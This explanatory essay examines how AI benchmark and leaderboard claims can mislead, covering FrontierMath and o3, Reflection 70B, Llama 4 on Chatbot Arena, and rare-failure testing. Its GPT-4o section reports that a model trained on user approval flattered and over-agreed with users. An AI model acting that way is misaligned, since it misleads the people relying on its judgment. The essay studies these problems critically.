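On the day of the announcement, Epoch AI added a line to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open.

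A developer that has the answers could train on them or use the benchmark to choose between versions of its model, and either would inflate the score. OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems. An employee also denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o3's development, in a statement that bruce relayed in *bruce's Shortform*. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's figure but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set, which was still unfinished.

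The economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would receive even the holdout problems, though not their solutions (Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*). A company determined to cheat could pay mathematicians to solve them. But withholding the solutions makes it much less likely that the company will train on them by accident, and anyone who tests a model through an API has to send the developer the questions.

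Later results are somewhat reassuring. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of harder problems, and gave OpenAI the solutions to only some of them. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 it could not (50%). Training on the visible problems should have produced the opposite pattern. But GPT-5.2 Pro is a later model than o3, and the two groups of problems may differ in difficulty.

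FrontierMath also contained many mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the main set and removed five, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Errors in the official answers usually lower a model's score because its correct answers are marked wrong, so both of o3's scores may have been too low. Wrong official answers can also help detect cheating, because a model that gives one has either made the same mistake as the problem's author or seen the answer. Checking o3 for such cases would require its December answers, which the public does not have.

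### Why the released model scored lower

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch reported that o3 had scored about 10% on FrontierMath (Crouse, 2025, in *OpenAI’s o3*). ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that o3 scored 41% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium run returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, but its score would have been 60% even if the other seven had all been correct.

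At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got about 30 of those (82%) right. Its full score could have been from 30% to 93%, depending on the missing answers. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be easier.

The 15-point FrontierMath gap is too large to be explained by chance. The December version of the benchmark had 180 problems, and Epoch tested the released model on 290 in April. The standard error is about 3.2 points for the December score and 1.8 for the April score, which gives about 3.7 for the difference. The gap is therefore about four standard errors, and random variation would produce one that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

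The change in the problem set could explain part of the gap. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* reports Glazer's breakdown of the problems o3 solved in December. About 40% came from the easiest of three tiers, 50% from the middle tier and 10% from the hardest, so a set with more hard problems would lower the score. But 25% of 180 is 45 problems, while 10% of 290 is 29. If Epoch kept the old problems and added 110 new ones, a model that solved the original 45 and failed every new problem would still have scored 15.5%.

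Test-time compute is probably the main reason for the FrontierMath gap. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice president of research, had said in December that o3 passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, notes that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The smaller o3-mini had shown a similar gap, with OpenAI reporting that it solved 32% of FrontierMath with a programming tool and Epoch measuring 11%. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer attributed OpenAI's higher scores to far longer reasoning than users could get.

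The ARC-AGI gap has more possible causes. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December version, could not use as much compute, and had been tuned for chat and other products. The released model could also take images as input. OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, but had not directly trained the released one on any. This training was legitimate, because the puzzles are meant for it and the 100 test puzzles were separate, but it may have helped a good deal. When ARC Prize published the December scores, it had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI knew how much the training contributed.

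Users with API access could have tested one of these explanations. In December, o3 had scored 82.8% on ARC-AGI-1's 400 public puzzles with six samples per puzzle. Users could have sampled the released model the same number of times and submitted the most common answers. A score near 83% would have suggested that the number of attempts mattered most, and a much lower score would have suggested that the model or its training mattered more. The chance to run this test is disappearing because OpenAI (2025) has removed o3 from ChatGPT and marked it for retirement from the API.

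### What the release of o3 settled

The release let the public test o3, and the results confirmed that OpenAI had made a large advance. At medium effort, the released o3 scored ten times GPT-4o's 5% on ARC-AGI-1. But the public tests neither confirmed nor refuted the December FrontierMath score of 25%, because the released model scored 10% under different conditions and the December score came from another model with much more compute. People were wrong, though, if they took the announcement to mean they would soon be able to use a model that scored 25%.

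To check the December score, Epoch would have needed to run the December model with the same settings, preferably on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. Epoch could have done this without a public release.

Public access was more useful for finding out what a FrontierMath score meant. Glazer had initially expected a model that scored 25% to "crush the IMO", the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former olympiad silver medallist describes trying o3-mini on other competition problems and finding it somewhat worse than the medallist had been in ninth grade. FrontierMath problems need answers that a program can mark, whereas olympiad problems require proofs, and skill at one may not carry over to the other. The comparison is imperfect because the medallist used the ordinary chat interface, with far less reasoning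 time than OpenAI had used. Still, outsiders who cannot see a benchmark's questions can learn a lot by giving the model questions they know well.

The release did not reveal why o3 was better than its predecessors. In December ARC Prize wrote that the result showed "architecture is everything", and guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, using a second model to judge them. It acknowledged this was speculation. Four months later, when the product was available to everyone, ARC Prize still called its ideas about the design speculative.

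Later models have far exceeded these scores. By October 2025, AI models had together solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. In September 2026, Epoch launched a benchmark of 68 problems that no mathematician had solved. But later progress does not confirm the December score either, because it only shows what other models could do.

### Reflection 70B

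On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model" and published its weights. He wrote that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested" (Davison, in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*). The model was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned on text generated by another startup, Glaive. Shumer credited a method called reflection tuning, which trains a model to look for mistakes in its first answer and correct them. In one example, the model counts two r's in "strawberry", checks again and changes its answer to three.

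Artificial Analysis tested the weights within days and found they performed worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer had started from. Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reports that they performed about as well as the older Llama 3 70B. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that Shumer blamed a faulty upload, which he said had mixed the weights of several models, and gave selected testers access to a private API.

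Artificial Analysis got much better results from the Reflection 70B API, though not as good as the announced scores. Its statement, reposted by Enigrand in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*, said it could not verify which model it was testing. A newer set of published weights again did much worse than the API. Artificial Analysis asked why Shumer would publish a different version from the one behind the API, and why the better weights were still unavailable.

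Some users suspected that the API was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Report*, a discussion started by gileneo, one user cited the API's answers about its identity, the hidden instructions it revealed and the way it divided text into tokens. Its answers about its identity are weak evidence, because a model trained on Claude's output may also call itself Claude. The tokens are better evidence, because different families of models divide text differently and fine-tuning Llama does not normally change how it does so. Another user replied that nobody could reproduce the problem.

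On 10 September Shumer apologised and wrote, "I got ahead of myself." Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published a post-mortem about three weeks later. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives the original and revised scores.

| Test | Announced | Post-mortem | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9 | 90.94 | +1.0 |
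| GPQA (graduate science) | 55.3 | 55.6 | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 91 | 89.02 | −2.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13 | 87.63 | −2.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2 | 95.22 | −4.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7 | 70.8 | −8.9 |

Chaudhary blamed a bug in the evaluation code for inflating some scores, including the two in mathematics. On GSM8K, the correction raised the error rate sixfold, from 0.8% to 4.8%. The two-point change on HumanEval matters much less, because it amounts to about three of the test's 164 problems.

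Chaudhary acknowledged that some of the API's suspicious behaviour could be reproduced, but denied that the API had ever used Claude. Chaudhary said that it had run on Glaive's computers and that Shumer had no access to its code or servers. If so, Shumer had offered testers a service that neither Shumer nor they could inspect. Chaudhary also admitted that the two of them had launched the model without checking that people could download and run it.

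With the post-mortem, Chaudhary published weights, training data, training scripts and evaluation code, so others could now rerun the training and evaluation. Many remained sceptical, and one Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary could have spent the intervening month training a new model to fit the story. Even a perfect replication would only show what the October weights could do, not that Shumer had them in September.

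Reflection tuning may still have been a good idea. Interconnects' *Artifacts Log 4* argued that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released a week after Reflection 70B, had largely validated it. But o1's success supports only the general idea that models do better when they spend longer on an answer. Testing whether Shumer's version worked would require fine-tuning Llama on the same problems with and without the reflections.

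### Checking that it is the same model

Outsiders found within a few days that Reflection 70B's published weights did not reach the announced scores. ARC Prize tested the December version of o3 before the announcement, but the public could not try o3 until almost four months later. Anyone who kept the Reflection files can still repeat the tests, while testing o3 depends on OpenAI keeping the model running.

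People could not tell from the released weights whether Shumer had a better model elsewhere. They could not tell from the private API either, because they did not know which model was answering them. OpenAI's API had the same weakness in principle, but OpenAI had told testers that the released o3 was not the December model, and ARC Prize had tested both. The problem also affects large companies and open-weight models. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 that people could not download ranked high on Chatbot Arena.

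Developers who plan to publish weights could prevent much of this confusion by publishing a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If Shumer had published the hash of the tested weights on 5 September, anyone could have checked whether a later upload was the same model. The hash would have ruled out the suspicion that Chaudhary trained a replacement, though it would not have proved that the scores were right. API users never see the files, so a hash doesn't help them. A developer can instead keep the tested version available to them under its own name, with the original settings, and charge what it costs to run. Few people would have paid $4,560 per puzzle to rerun o3's best ARC-AGI result, but one independent tester with a grant would have been enough to check it.

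## Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena: ranking models by public votes

In April 2025 Meta published the weights of a language model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised it with a rating from the public voting site Chatbot Arena. As with Reflection 70B, the model people could download was not the version that had earned the rating. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now a company called Arena.

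### From votes to ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it, labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. Because visitors write their own prompts, developers cannot simply train a model on an answer key.

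Hiding the models' names stops people from voting based on reputation. AI judges may need the same precaution. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had seven language models mark answers with and without the name of the model that wrote them. The names made little difference on factual questions, but some judges changed their marks on politically sensitive ones. The study used only 58 questions and made dozens of comparisons, so a few of these changes could be due to chance.

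A simple percentage of wins would be misleading, because a model could do well by meeting weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a rating R and predicts each contest from the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 30 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.075), or about 0.84, so A should win 1/1.84, or about 54%, of the votes that name a winner. The formula also predicts results between models that voters have never compared. If A leads B by 60 points and B leads C by 40, A leads C by 100 and should beat it 64% of the time. Arena chooses the ratings that make the votes it has collected most probable.

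Establishing a small lead takes many votes. The last column of this table shows how many decided votes between two models are needed before the lead's 95% interval excludes zero.

| Lead in points | Share of decided votes | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | about 116,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 30 | 54.3% | about 520 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |

After n votes between two evenly matched models, each model's share of the votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Chiang and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty in their rankings. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place.

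Arena ratings measure only how much people prefer one model over another. Adding 100 points to every rating would not change any prediction of how two models would fare against each other, so a rating cannot show whether any of the answers were good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena votes to study how people's standards rise. Arena suits this purpose because many of its models stay fixed for many months while the public judging them changes.

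### Two versions of Maverick

Meta's launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted, advertised an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is the rating system the site used before it switched to Bradley-Terry.) According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who tried the downloadable model were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it.

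Within days, Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted than other models', with frequent emoticons. The operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to please voters. They also added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April.

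The version's name on the site included the word "Experimental", so Meta had not hidden its status. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules allowed customised models, but that readers were not told the result did not apply to the free download. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on hosting services that were still adjusting their software. Software problems might explain why some copies performed badly, but the version on the site and the free download would have differed even if the software had worked perfectly.

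The drop to 32nd place also makes the released model look worse than it was, because many models on the leaderboard were only a few points apart. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked when it came out, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The Arena rating was misleading mainly about how much people would like the model.

Chatbot Arena's operators were able to correct the record within a week because they could test the public model. If Meta had kept both versions private, readers would have seen only the rating of 1417. After the episode, the operators changed their policies to prevent similar confusion.

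### The best of 27

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta had tried. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this interest. The team combined records of 2 million contests between 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 random contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed to Meta 27 private variants tested in the run-up to Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. They attributed 10 to Google and none to academic laboratories. Models can be wrong about their makers, so these counts are approximate.

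Developers could test several variants and publish only the score of the one they liked best. Choosing the variant with the highest score inflates the published rating even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest score usually owes something to luck. If each rating has a standard error of s, the highest of two exceeds the true rating by 0.56s on average, the highest of ten by about 1.5s, and the highest of 27 by about 2s. With 3,000 votes per variant, s is 6.3 points, so the highest of 27 would be overrated by about 13 points on average.

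Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain but described it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of ratings in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would disappear as new votes came in. LMArena's argument is stronger. The standard-error calculation gives about 14 points for 50 variants, close to LMArena's estimate. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require ratings with a standard deviation of about 65 points, ten times the sampling error after 3,000 votes.

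The researchers also entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, without telling the operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the scores' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score benefits from that noise. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097.

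When variants differ in quality, choosing the best one is a reasonable way to develop a product. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Maverick's high rank probably came more from this kind of selection than from luck, since 13 points are unlikely to explain a fall of thirty places and the published answers had a distinctive style. But LMArena's argument supports the rating only if the developer releases the version that voters chose.

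If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model collected another 2,000 votes. This helps, but may not be enough. After 2,000 votes each, the top-rated of 27 equally good variants would have a rating about 16 points too high. If those early votes still counted, another 2,000 would reduce the error only to about 8 points. Rating the released model solely on votes cast after its selection would remove this bias.

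### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

Readers usually don't know how many variants a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how many hidden tries it would take before a published lead was no longer good evidence. That number depends on how similar the variants' errors are. Entering more identical models gains nothing if they answer the same questions, because they all get the same score, but each model with unrelated errors gives the developer another chance at a high score. In their examples, selecting from 27 related variants had the same effect as selecting from between 5 and 19 unrelated ones.

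They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored models on fixed questions. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming no hidden selection. The median lead was only 0.17 standard errors. Two of the other three leads lost their support after a correction for 27 hidden variants. They could not judge the third with the main method, but it held up under a simpler and usually stricter correction.

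On that leaderboard, hidden selection was therefore a smaller problem than people treating near-ties as a ranking. It could matter more on Arena, where different visitors judge the variants on different prompts. The chance errors in the variants' scores are then closer to independent, so testing 27 variants may give a developer nearly 27 independent chances at a lucky score. The calculation also assumes that the developer chose its variants before seeing any scores, so it does not cover a developer that uses each round of votes to design the next round's variants. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards publish the number of candidates and evidence of when the developer chose them, or test the winner on new data.

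### Who gets the votes

Singh and colleagues also complained that Arena gave some developers far more votes and prompts than others. At their peak, OpenAI's and Google's most-shown models each appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka's. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

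LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer can test as many variants as capacity allows. It also put the share of open models at 40.9% and said the researchers had reported 8.8%. The actual gap is smaller, because the 8.8% covers only fully open models. Adding the researchers' 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.5%.

More contests make a rating more precise, but the prompts may be more valuable to a developer. Visitors often ask the same things, and 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To measure how much this data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, with an AI judging the answers. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5%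 of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, while the copy trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Between those two copies, the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

LMArena objected that this experiment involved no human votes. ArenaHard rankings generally match Arena's closely, but a model trained on Arena data won't necessarily make a similar gain with real voters. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can get much better at answering Arena's questions without learning more about the world.

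Arena also retires models, which can distort the ratings of those that remain. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the contests stay much the same over time, but the share of English prompts fell from over 80% to nearly 50% in less than two years. A multilingual model retired early would keep a rating based mostly on English prompts. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, but the site's code listed only 47 as retired. LMArena promised to label retired models clearly.

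### What voters reward and what they miss

A vote records which answer someone preferred, whatever the reason. Accuracy is one reason, and Chiang and colleagues found that Arena votes agreed well with experts' votes. But that was in early 2024, when models probably made more mistakes that an ordinary visitor could spot. A visitor who asks for a proof and can't follow either answer can only judge which one looks more convincing.

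Length and formatting also attract votes. Arena corrects for this with style control, which adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in these features. It uses all the votes to estimate how much these differences sway people, then rates models with that effect removed. The correction lowered the experimental Maverick from second place to fifth, still far above the released version's 32nd place.

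Either the two versions also differed in substance, or voters liked something about the style that the correction did not measure, possibly its tone. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI complained that almost every Llama 4 answer opened by praising the question. One reader's impression is weak evidence, but people like agreement, and OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o that same month came partly from training on users' approval. Style control can also remove too much, since some answers are longer because they contain more information.

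Arena votes cannot measure how well models do tasks that visitors are unable to submit. When Singh and colleagues examined the site, it limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens of English. Voters therefore could not have discovered Maverick's weakness with very long texts. On Fiction.live's questions about long stories, Maverick got 28.1% right at 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%. The visitors' interests are also unusual. One set of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer.

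Some experienced users came to distrust the ranking. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, tried a Gemini model that ranked first by a wide margin and was disappointed. He preferred Claude 3.5 for everyday work, although it ranked much lower. His experience is a good reason to try a model on one's own work before choosing it, though it is weaker evidence of what the public likes than thousands of votes.

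### Anonymous trials before release

Testing an unnamed model on Arena is a partial form of public release. The developer does not have to launch a product or commit to keeping the model available, but thousands of strangers try it on their own questions. This is a better way to find out what people prefer than a private beta, because the developer does not pick the testers, who do not know which model they are judging.

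Anonymous testing on Chatbot Arena is much worse for checking claims about anything other than voters' preferences, because visitors cannot choose which model they get. If a model appears in 5% of contests, asking it a particular set of 100 questions takes about 2,000 contests. Outsiders also cannot measure its price or rerun a benchmark, and the developer can withdraw it before anyone knows what it was. The lack of choice does make misuse harder, since an attacker cannot reliably reach the model or continue an earlier conversation.

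The models' anonymity is also imperfect. Singh and colleagues could identify private models by asking them what they were, and a company's supporters could do the same before voting. Arena discards conversations that mention the names of models or their makers, but this filter cannot detect voters who recognise a model by its style.

Arena publishes results only for models that the public can use, so a variant that scores badly and is never released leaves no public record. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants each developer may test at once, for example to three. Publishing every failure might discourage developers from testing experimental ideas. A new round of voting on the released model would correct the winner's rating without discouraging them, but the public still would not know how many attempts the developer needed, which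 matters to anyone judging how reliable its methods are.

### Arena in 2026

Arena is now a large business, with more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes by its own count (Arena, 2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue reached $100 million in June, eight months after the company began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Its paying customers include companies it ranks, though Arena's *$100M in eight months* describes the platform as free and independent. This makes clear rules about private testing more important, although it is not evidence that Arena sells ranks, and customers cannot choose the voters.

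According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, these were the leading ratings for text on 16–22 November.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
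| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,315 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |

The margins of error for the top three models overlap, so the votes do not establish which is best. The models ranked seventh to tenth were within two points of one another. Picking the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants gives an expected gain of 13 points, which would have moved Claude Fable 5.2 from seventh to third. A week later, IT之家 reported the same two leaders with unchanged ratings.

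The order changes with the task. Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Fable 5.2 by 24 points on the text leaderboard, which means it should win about 53% of decided votes between the two. On the leaderboard for building web pages, where visitors can see and click on what the models built, Fable 5.2 led Carbon by 55 points and should win about 58%. Fable 5.2 also led the agent leaderboard, which scores models on multi-step tasks using percentages instead of Bradley-Terry ratings.

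Other sites now run similar contests. Sacra's *Design Arena* describes one that ranks AI-made websites, games and images, and says that models need around 200 comparisons for a reliable rating. After 200 votes, the 95% margin of error is about 48 points either way. The first and tenth text models on Arena were only 26 points apart, so a test that small can identify a poor model but cannot rank the best ones.

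## GPT-4o's April 2025 update: what mass use finds and what users misjudge

Users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, can rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, much as visitors to Arena vote on answers. In April 2025 OpenAI used those ratings in a new way to train GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version had passed the company's tests and done well in a trial with real users, but it flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

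### From launch to rollback

OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate their answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to the model's memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI offered no ablation to support it, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

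The new version scored well on fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving it to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that this version, known inside the company as HH, stood out from the other candidates. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it, thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the trial had liked it.

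Accounts differ about how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In either case, the testers' only evidence against the favourable numbers was an impression.

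The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

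The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, but the company wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people had used that version for about a month without forcing a rollback. One of the first warnings came in March, when Altman received emails from people thrilled that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Public use exposed a sudden increase in flattery within two days, but took much longer to expose flattery that people enjoyed or had got used to.

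### Why the trial misled OpenAI

OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The A/B test could not make up for this, because it measured approval and return visits, and flattery can increase both. Testing ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. A user who hears that a bad business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up at once and discover the plan's flaws months later, after the click has shaped the model.

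*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of another chatbot in public use, identifies more specific biases. People often click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. They tend not to click it for a clarifying question but do for the concrete answer that follows, so predictions of their clicks favour long answers over questions. The share of positive clicks also varies between tasks, so a program can predict clicks well by identifying the type of conversation, without evaluating the answer. After a failed experiment, the chatbot's developers stopped training directly on predicted clicks and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

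Users may also approve of conversations that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' feedback on Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting their view of reality, got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. The researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a better answer, so users may have been approving of something other than the harmful parts.

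OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. For some updates, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model early. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which click data doesn't show, but they probably like the chatbot more than most people do. Giving testers' impressions more weight is the most useful of these changes, if the company sticks to it under pressure. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and one of the goals was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

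### How rare failures escape testing

HH's flattery was common, so a small test could have found it by measuring the right thing. Other failures are so rare that even a well-designed test will probably miss them. If a model fails in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The 95% upper limit for the failure rate after n tests with no failures is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be 0.03%, or 30,000 failures a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But to show with the same confidence that the service will average no more than one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean tests.

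Mass use exposes rare failures because of its volume. A failure that happens once in a million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they often don't.

Developers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability r that a given question would produce a harmful answer. Even a question the model almost always refuses may have an r of 0.1%. They found that −ln r for the most dangerous question in a set tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the set grows tenfold.

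If the worst of 100 questions has an r of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has an r of 1%, then −ln r has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Cutting it by a third twice more gives 3.1 and 2.0, so the worst of 10,000 questions should have an r of about 5%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a test which found no problems is misleading, but a tenfold error could easily change a release decision. The method also assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from each refusal.

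### What complaints and clicks leave out

Public use is a more reliable way to discover that a failure exists than to measure how often it happens, because few users report anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied 372 users of a chat tool for programmers, who had about 6,300 conversations over nine weeks and clicked a thumbs button in only 2% of them. If ChatGPT's users gave ratings at the same rate, 100 failures a day would produce about two ratings, among two million others.

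Written replies have a different bias from clicks. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users in public chat logs often criticise the model in later messages but rarely praise it. A developer could therefore think a good model is failing if it reads only these replies, or overrate a flattering model if it counts only clicks.

Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators advise against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. If a side effect never appeared in the clinical trials, they prefer to set an upper limit on its frequency with the rule of three. This can make a very rare side effect look more common than it is, but the number of people in the trials is known.

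Complaints also come mainly from the people who feel most strongly, so OpenAI could not judge from their volume what most users wanted. In August 2025 it made GPT-5, which flattered people less, the default model, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Within a year, OpenAI had faced loud complaints about too much flattery and then about too little. When it prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) described a user revolt, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model every day.

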